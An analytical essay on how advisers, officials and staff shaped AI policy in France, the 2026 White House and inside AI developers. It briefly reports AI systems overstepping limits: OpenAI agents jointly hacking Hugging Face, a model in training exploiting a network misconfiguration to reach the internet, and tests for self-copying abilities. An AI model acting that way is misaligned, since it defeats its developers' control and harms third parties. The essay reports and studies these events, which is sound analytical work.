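His reasons are partly constitutional. In Britain, prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can press them, so it makes sense for ControlAI to brief legislators, and it has briefed more than 140 so far. The French president dominates, and EU law has already settled much of what the country's parliament might decide. He would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade the whole legislature.

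He began by bringing urgent talking points to meetings, a method he calls the bazooka. It can work on legislators, because there are hundreds of them and one bad meeting does little harm. It is risky where three or four officials decide everything and all know one another. He now prefers to ask what an official is working on and send a short, useful note, often on a subject other than AI. Months later the official may call with a question about AI, and by then will trust his answer.

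He gives some results that others could check. CeSIA worked on the questionnaire about safety practices that AI companies answer under the G7's Hiroshima process, and made sure it covered whistleblower protection and the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It also contributed to a UNESCO draft on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments should forbid, and commissioned a poll in which French people favoured such limits by nine to one. An adviser can use that figure to tell a minister that the idea is politically safe.

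The essay opened with a long list of achievements in AI governance. A commenter who works closely with the French policy world thought that even those the co-founder partly credited to CeSIA would probably have happened without it. The co-founder agreed that credit is hard to assign and edited the essay to say that CeSIA had been absent from the great majority of the meetings. He also conceded that public pressure may have created the opportunities that private advisers used.

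The same commenter pointed out that private advice has nothing to correct it. A bad public report attracts criticism, and its authors lose some reputation, but nobody reviews a bad memo to a minister's adviser. If the memo puts the adviser off, other groups may lose their access without ever learning why. The commenter also saw a temptation to flatter, because people who want to be invited back have a reason not to raise unwelcome subjects. The co-founder had noticed this danger too, writing that at some point one has to say what one really believes. The commenter recommended keeping the private meetings but explaining one's views and reasoning openly.

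One of CeSIA's main measures of success is how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that officials cite only language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the government has shaped the group. A group could raise its count by asking for less. For the same reason, official uptake of a proposal is weak evidence of influence when advisers chose it by guessing what officials would accept.

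Public concern can also influence policy more than briefings do. The co-founder first wrote that the general public has no power, then withdrew the claim. He noted that child safety dominates AI policy in several countries mostly because voters care about it, not because experts ranked it first. Advisers can also lose their private access when an election removes everyone who trusts them, as happened to the specialists behind the chip controls.

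### The four tests

The AI safety network passes the test of priority because its members had turned the fear of losing control of machines into research problems, job descriptions and policy proposals well before governments took an interest. They did not originate this fear, which Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Results on the other tests vary from place to place.

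| Case | Access | Uptake | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in Congress, 2023 | Strong, with posts in key Senate offices | Weak; OpenAI's head had also proposed licensing | No clear sign |
| Britain's institute, 2023 | Strong, through its chair and staff | Strong, in the tests it ran and the summit's wording | Probably large for its aims, smaller for whether Britain acted |
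| Private briefings in France, to 2026 | Strong, by the adviser's own account | Some, in the Hiroshima questions | Unknown |
| Qiushi essay, 2026 | Unknown | The idea, but no distinctive wording | Unknown |

Even in Britain the last test is uncertain. A sceptic quoted in *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests that the Pope and the UN might have made the same statements without the movement, because films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar. But those films had been around for decades without leading any government to test AI models. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a better rival explanation and probably accounts for the timing. It doesn't explain why Britain set up an institute to look for dangerous abilities rather than one for privacy, jobs or discrimination. For dangerous abilities, the network had a remedy ready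 and people to staff the institute.

### What insiders and outsiders miss

An insider sees his own meetings but not his rivals', so if a sentence from his memo appears in an official document, he can't tell whether other memos contained it too. He may also have a narrow view of which questions are open. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field about its strategy and mistakes, and acknowledges that everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI threatens human existence. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from there was available to respond. Such interviews show where people who share a belief disagree, but they are little help in judging whether the belief is right.

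Former insiders can err in the opposite direction. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, told Hendrix that without its ideologies hardly anyone would now be discussing human-level AI. The ties two DeepMind founders had to the movement are some evidence for this. But Google and Microsoft invested billions because they expected profits, and they might have funded similar research under another name. Sabatier's "devil shift", the tendency to overestimate an opponent's power, is a particular danger for people who change sides.

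Counting grants or friendships can mislead an outsider too. Ahmed found that some computer science professors took FTX money as an ordinary research grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She also met people who wore clothes with the effective altruism logo but said they disagreed with much of the movement and just liked the community. Counting all of them as believers will overstate the size of the network. But Ahmed and her colleagues also saw forum posts advising members not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, so a map based on public statements will leave some members out.

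Ahmed suggests that researchers and advisers disclose their funding, as scientists do when a tobacco company pays for a study. Disclosure would show who was connected to whom, but not whose advice an official followed. To show that, governments would have to release drafts. For example, if the OECD, which runs the Hiroshima reporting process, published each version of the questionnaire and named whoever proposed each change, anyone could quickly check CeSIA's claim.

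## Press accounts of the struggle over AI policy in the White House, 2026

In May 2026, President Trump dropped an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. Somebody leaked a draft, which governments rarely release, and by that evening reporters had officials' accounts of what had happened. Historians of Carter's advisers had to wait decades for comparable papers, but they could read what people wrote before knowing how the argument would end. Most of the sources for 2026 gave their accounts just after they had won or lost the argument.

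### Mythos and the draft order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump repealed President Biden's main order on AI. That order had required companies to share safety test results for powerful models before releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, argued for limited government involvement.

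In the spring of 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, but held back a general release because hackers might use it against banks and hospitals. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, a senior official called the model a "red flashing light" that led to days of round-the-clock calls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared for the banking system and persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, of the danger, though she had not usually dealt with AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she then helped reopen contact between the administration and Anthropic, which had been feuding.

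At the end of April, the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, began discussing an executive order on AI with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, says that the office asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements and that the text skipped the usual review by other agencies. Fortune (2026) reports that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording. Both accounts could be true if a few people from each department took part informally.

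The draft required little of companies. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, it mostly directed agencies to strengthen their own computer defences. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. A developer could ask the government whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing. Trump's staff had therefore revived the early government access he had abolished 16 months before, but made it voluntary.

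### The call and the shorter order

According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, three officials, including Cairncross, had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday 20 May he began to object that a voluntary review might become compulsory in practice. The next morning he phoned Trump without telling the White House staff, and Trump called off the ceremony.

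The Wall Street Journal reports that Wiles and Bessent then urged Trump to sign a "slimmed-down" order, which he did on 2 June. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the shelved version and noted one change, a cut from 90 days to 30. The companies that had wanted 14 days therefore got about four-fifths of the reduction they asked for. The published order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), still includes the Treasury's clearinghouse, classified tests to decide which models it covers, and the clause against licensing.

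The cut had limited effect because companies could refuse the review altogether. Sacks's side may have had more influence earlier, though less visibly. The drafters knew that the president disliked regulation, and they ruled out licensing before anyone called him.

The clause protected Anthropic only until the second week of June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on the company and its Fable and Mythos models were taken offline. Axios described the result as a de facto licensing regime that might later extend to other developers.

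### Two camps, or three

The cautious camp consisted mainly of Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross. They described AI as a means of attacking banks, hospitals and utilities, which made early testing the natural remedy. The other camp included Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. They presented AI as a race with China in which the United States could lose its lead through any delay. Both camps treated AI as a security issue and disagreed mostly about the remedy. Sacks accepted that Mythos was a legitimate worry but argued, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Jakarta Post, that government approvals would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", since developers were already withholding such models.

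Politico's sources described a third camp, in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions to keep China from getting models like Mythos. Yet in October *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) grouped Michael with Sacks as wary of regulation. Michael may have wanted strict control over who got the models but little over how companies developed them. If so, "for" and "against" regulation don't describe these officials' views well.

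The cautious camp was also divided. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Axios quotes an industry source who could not see what expertise qualified the Treasury for its role in the May draft. Bessent may have sincerely feared for the banks, but the remedy also enlarged his department, so his advocacy alone doesn't show which mattered more to him.

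In the months after the May dispute, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily, sometimes with intelligence agencies, and with health officials when the subject was biological weapons. They also held regular calls with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and with executives at Anthropic. Their alarm grew in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents acted together to hack the company Hugging Face.

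Their opponents often went straight to Trump. Brzezinski gained influence over Carter partly by controlling the paperwork, but in May 2026 the officials who controlled the paperwork lost out after a telephone call. Semafor reports that executives also won over sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office. In September, some AI executives, whose companies were by then adopting their own limits, joined lawmakers in calling for a coordinated slowdown. Trump replied that the only regulation AI needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he called in to a live podcast recording where Sacks and Huang were on stage, and Huang praised his remarks.

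### The stalled regulator and the accord

During the summer Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed an industry-funded body to set standards for the AI industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. The idea got as far as a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen the draft.

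Many executives liked the plan, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk did not. The Wall Street Journal reports that in separate conversations with Trump they questioned who would choose the body's members and warned that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not set up the body.

At the end of September, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed it to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then wrote it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving these promises legal force.

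Both plans relied on the industry, but Hassabis's would have put one body in charge of standards for every company. Under the accord, each company checks itself and hires its own auditor. If Zuckerberg did write the text, this is the clearest case in the dispute of someone's ideas being adopted, and he headed a company that the accord covers.

The change of mood that made an accord possible had other causes. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* places a series of policy changes by Trump after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about AI's dangers. Kingdon's distinction between timing and content applies here. Public alarm helps explain why Trump wanted an agreement that month, and Zuckerberg's draft helps explain the form it took.

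### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that he has ordered the executive branch to use the term, partly to improve the technology's poor public image.

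The Force brings the rival camps together. Its members include Bessent, Vice-President JD Vance and Michael, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the government's personnel office, is co-chair. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

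The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day term that runs until mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, will write the study, so he will help define the risks that the Force considers. This influence is less visible than a call to the president but may last longer. The Force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

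Meanwhile the White House was taking over the government's AI testing centre, a small unit of the Commerce Department. In April it had forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. In June officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October The Information reported a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November the Associated Press said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

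Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, argued that the choice of Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. This resembles securitization, but unusually, companies other than Anthropic in June kept their freedom to release models, while the public lost access to the government's test results.

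On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A day earlier, three agencies had said that recent AI discoveries affected the security of some encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they listed financial services among the critical sectors, so Bessent's original concern was still shaping the government's work.

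### How far to trust unnamed officials

Many news sites reported Sacks's call, but only a few did their own reporting. The Decoder and AFP, for example, mostly repeated Politico, the Washington Post and Axios. Politico's account, *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, relies on one senior White House official and two other people. The Wall Street Journal adds that Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump. Some of the apparent agreement between outlets could therefore come from what she told colleagues, and she was on the losing side that morning.

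The staff had already invited the heads of the largest technology companies, so they had reason to blame an adviser acting alone, which was less embarrassing than admitting that they had never secured the president's agreement. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

The attribution of a remark can also change as outlets repeat it. Axios attributed the comment that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed source. The Decoder attributed it to a government official, and Lennett attributed it to Sacks. The mistaken attribution to Sacks is easy to believe because he does talk about "doomers".

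The sources disagree most about whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he called off the signing, as Axios reported, or afterwards, as Musk and Meta say. The Washington Post also credited the two men with helping to change Trump's mind. But one of the Post's sources supported the denials, according to enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Post's story in Greek. The source said that Trump decided to postpone after speaking to Sacks and other industry figures, and didn't speak to Musk and Zuckerberg until Thursday afternoon. Trump had already told reporters about the postponement by then.

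On 29 May TechCentral.ie quoted an anonymous senior White House official as saying that the order was delayed, not cancelled, and that a clause might change "here and there". Four days later Trump signed a nearly identical text with a shorter review. The official's prediction was unusually accurate, and an accurate prediction is better evidence that a source is well informed than a vivid story told afterwards.

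| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trump postponed the order and gave China as his reason | His own words to reporters | Conclusive |
| The review window fell from 90 days to 30 | Leaked draft and published order | Conclusive |
| Sacks telephoned Trump that morning | Unnamed officials in several outlets, and no reported denial | Strong |
| Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop the order | Unnamed sources who disagree about the timing, and denials from Musk and Meta | Weak |
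| Officials drafted an order for an industry regulator | Two people who saw it, and separate reporting by another newspaper | Strong |
| Three executives blocked that regulator | One newspaper's unnamed sources | Moderate |
| The White House took closer control of the testing centre | A White House official and two former officials, in separate reports | Strong |

The evidence about the testing centre is good because its sources had different loyalties. The White House official defended the change as a way to fix poor coordination, while the former officials feared reprisals against current staff.

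### An event, a belief and business interests

Mythos best explains why the problem reached the White House agenda when it did. The president who had repealed Biden's rules was still in office, and there had been no election since. Wiles had shown little interest in AI before Mythos appeared, and some of her colleagues had to ask people in the industry how things worked.

But Mythos was an unusual focusing event because, unlike with an air crash, Anthropic chose when to reveal the model and how to describe the danger. The company belongs to the network of people who worry about catastrophic AI, so their shared belief may have had some influence through the event itself. Sacks thought so, and accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using the model to build a permanent bureaucracy. Still, the banks took the danger seriously, and the Hugging Face attack in July would probably have alarmed officials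 even if Anthropic had said nothing. If so, Mythos brought the issue forward by a few months.

Wiles and Bessent do not look much like a group formed around shared ideas. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they shared a theory of AI before the spring, and Mythos seems to have convinced them. Sacks fits the description better, because he held his view of the race with China before Mythos and kept it after leaving his post. But Trump already disliked regulation and wanted to beat China, so Sacks may have done little more in May than remind him of his own opinions. That would explain why one call stopped the order and why it came back within two weeks.

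There were donors on both sides, so donations better explain why so many executives could reach the president than what he decided. Greg Brockman, a senior OpenAI executive, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump and organisations linked to him, and Altman attended Trump's fundraisers. OpenAI supported the May order, yet Trump dropped it. Huang and Meta, who wanted less regulation, pledged money for the new White House ballroom.

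Commercial rivalry explains more of the dispute over the industry regulator. Musk and Zuckerberg expected three developers to dominate it, and their own companies compete with those developers. Support for regulation may also be self-interested, because large developers can afford to comply with rules that smaller ones can't. Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

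Voters also put pressure on the White House. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for compulsory testing, but the president moved in the opposite direction. Rowe (2026) reports in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House cancelled the panel after Democrats won the midterm elections in November. The accord that Zuckerberg is said to have written stayed in force.

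## Company records: how small groups set priorities inside AI developers

Under the White House accord, each company checks itself, so the care that goes into a new model depends largely on people inside the company. The **AI developers** that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agendas much as governments do, and small groups inside and around these companies compete to set those agendas.

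### What an agenda is in a company

A company's priorities show in how it allocates computing power and skilled staff and schedules launches. In April 2026, after OpenAI had given up video generation, its president, Greg Brockman, explained the choice in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The company had ranked a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks above its other possible products, but lacked the computing power for even those two. Safety research needs the same chips, so the number it gets is better evidence of its priority than a mission statement.

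Rules for releasing a model are also part of the agenda, because they determine which dangers executives must deal with before a launch. A **safety framework** is an AI developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under OpenAI's first framework, the chief executive made the day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Three years later, an advisory group may review such decisions and a board committee may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

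Much of Kingdon's theory carries over to companies, where an accident can also push a problem up the agenda and help whoever has a remedy ready. Garrison's work on inner circles applies too, since a chief executive and a few senior researchers allocate most of the computing power. Employees who lose an argument can go venue shopping by taking it to reporters, courts or legislators. But company executives worry about investors, customers, rivals and staff who would be hard to replace, rather than voters or an official opposition.

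### From a testing team to state law

In 2022 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, began leading a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded. The team, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things without help, such as copying themselves to new computers. In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test GPT-4 and Claude. At the end of that year it became an independent organisation called METR.

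During 2023 the team developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer names in advance the abilities that its current safeguards could not contain and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these abilities before better safeguards are ready, the developer stops. This could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. An executive who thought such abilities were decades away lost little by promising to stop if they appeared, and a researcher who expected them in two years had that promise in place.

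Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that ARC Evals had originated the approach and inspired its policy. An investigator who had only the publication dates would wrongly conclude that Anthropic thought of it first.

In October OpenAI announced that it was preparing a policy too. It compared its existing joint board with Microsoft, which approved the release of the strongest models, to what people were calling responsible scaling policies. The team's term had reached a second company within weeks. The joint board dealt only with release, but the framework that OpenAI published in December also covered development. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would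 release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one that it could not bring below critical. Aleksander Madry, who led this work with a team of four, told Axios that he hoped other companies would do something similar and that the framework could be a model for regulation.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the three leading developers all set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, though they use different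 names for them.

State legislators then took up the idea. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers write and follow safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its practices to California's law and the European Union's code for AI developers.

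By Anthropic's own account, the team passes the test of priority. It also had excellent access, because it was testing the companies' unreleased models and some of its members had worked with the companies' researchers. The structure of the frameworks is strong evidence of uptake. Most industries regulate on the basis of accidents or measured harm, so three competitors are unlikely to have independently chosen thresholds for what a product might be able to do.

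Without the team, the companies would probably still have published some safety rules. They had made voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, the Bletchley summit was approaching, and the British government was asking them for their policies. Frameworks also suited the companies as an alternative to government rules. The team's most distinctive contribution was the promise to stop. SB 53 doesn't include that promise because it lets each developer decide which abilities are too dangerous and what to do about them.

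### How the rules loosened

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* reduced the company's four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", and moved the risk that models might manipulate people's opinions out of the framework and into the company's ordinary product rules. The framework now covered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Political persuasion usually works gradually, and its effects are hard to measure. But five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies faced much the same danger and reached opposite decisions, so the decisions must have depended partly on who made them.

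Competition gave companies another reason to relax their safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, and OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if the same ability is already available elsewhere. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can trigger it for all the others, allowing them to lower their safeguards too.

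Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety work. The chief executive, the board and a trust that appoints some of the directors can each block a major advance in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and complains that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions.

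Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary flexibility. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists choices that cost the company money. He says it held back its Mythos models from February to June 2026, accepted biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, and argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. These costs are some evidence that the company's leaders mean what they say. But the leaders could have decided otherwise, and the original idea was meant to take that choice away.

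Sabatier would expect a coalition to give up details before its core beliefs. The companies did the reverse with the frameworks, keeping the thresholds, tests and reports but dropping or weakening the promise to stop. The team at METR could not defend the core of its idea once other people were in charge of it.

### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to solve what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team, which aimed to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

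The wording allowed the team's share to shrink. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power. The team would be due 20 units, or five a year over four years. If the company used 250 units in the third year, the team's five would be 2 percent of the total. The company also gave no schedule, so it could delay most of the 20 units without breaking its promise.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had struggled for computing power and had been "sailing against the wind". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after the announcement and moved its members to other groups.

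The team had done better than most groups with a shared idea. Its leaders held the idea before the company adopted it, one of them sat on the board, and the company had publicly promised the team a specific resource, computing power. But the team did not control the chips. Nobody outside the company could check how many the team had received, no delivery deadline had passed, and the people who allocated the chips were also trying to meet demand for ChatGPT. The pledge put the problem on OpenAI's public agenda, but the company's budget for computing power was separate and mattered more.

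### Five days in November 2023

By the time the team collapsed, Sutskever had lost much of his influence in a fight over who should run OpenAI. The company was unusual in that the board of a non-profit controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

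Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the firing only minutes before the announcement and later offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. The directors appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

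The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. People have often described the dismissal instead as an attempt by believers in catastrophic risk to slow the company down. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so distrust and concern about safety may have been hard to separate. But if WilmerHale was right, the four directors were not an ideational group in the full sense, because they shared a distrust of Altman more than a view about the danger of AI.

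The directors had the legal authority that the superalignment team lacked, but they had no agreed successor to Altman and had not won over the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. They also had no public account of what Altman had done, so other people supplied the explanation. Kingdon's entrepreneurs spend years softening up the people whose consent they will need, but the directors had kept their plan secret from nearly all of those people.

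A month later OpenAI published the framework that let the board overrule the chief executive on safety. Axios reported that the company was trying to improve its governance after the crisis. The framework clarified the board's formal power, but the crisis had just shown how hard it was for directors to use that power without the support of the staff.

### What staff can do

Haydn Belfield had explained the source of that support three years before the crisis. His paper *Activism by the AI Community* treats AI researchers as workers who can bargain as well as experts who can persuade. A group has bargaining power when it can harm the other side by refusing to agree and can withstand the harm to itself. Companies competed for a small number of specialists, some of whom earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little experience, so ignoring a threat to leave was expensive. The researchers' shared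 culture also made it easier for them to act together.

His clearest case is Project Maven, a contract under which Google supplied AI to the US Department of Defense. After the press revealed it in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and the walkout helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Protests at technology companies against work for US immigration agencies had less clear results.

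The Maven case does well on all four tests. The staff objected first, they could reach the executives, the decision included the remedy they asked for, and Google would otherwise have had little reason to give up the contract. But in February 2025, when its rivals were already working with the armed forces, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. A bargain that depends on the labour market can lapse when the market or staff opinion changes, unless it becomes law.

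In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. They wanted companies to stop making staff sign agreements not to criticise them, to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. By Jacobs's standard, his refusal is strong evidence of sincere belief. OpenAI had already released most former staff from the agreements in May, after reporters exposed them, so the letter did not cause that. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 are a more likely effect of the letter.

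In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. They opposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, saying it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had the power to block the plan, so their involvement explains OpenAI's decision better than the brief does, though the former staff may have made the plan harder to defend.

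In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His warning came before a series of changes in Trump's policy. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. He argued that new rules would not be enough without a change in culture, according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In the same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

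One resignation does little harm to a large company, so these warnings affected the press and the White House more than the companies' training schedules. Collective threats to resign have more force, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. That episode also shows that staff don't always push in the same direction. Because their skills were scarce, employees could force Google to give up a military contract and OpenAI's directors to take back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted.

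Recruits can also influence companies. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz questions this account because applicants know what Anthropic likes to hear and may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. Rivals may then copy it for the wrong reason. The story is also convenient for Amodei because it supports his strategy of competing at the front of the field to improve everyone's standards.

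### The pauses of 2026

The largest changes of 2026 followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI says in an account of its new model, Astra, that it restarted that run on 28 August after meeting new security requirements.

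On 20 September a model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. By November it was training its strongest models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

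The accidents explain the timing of these decisions, but the framework may have influenced their content. In August OpenAI announced that Astra models might have reached the critical level of ability in cyberattacks, so it required its strictest security for any work with them. The 2025 rules require safeguards for models rated critical during development as well as before release. The people who wrote those rules had given the company a reason to stop training, not just to delay a product. But any company whose software had broken into another firm would have had to act, and OpenAI conceded that its rules were out of date and began to rewrite them.

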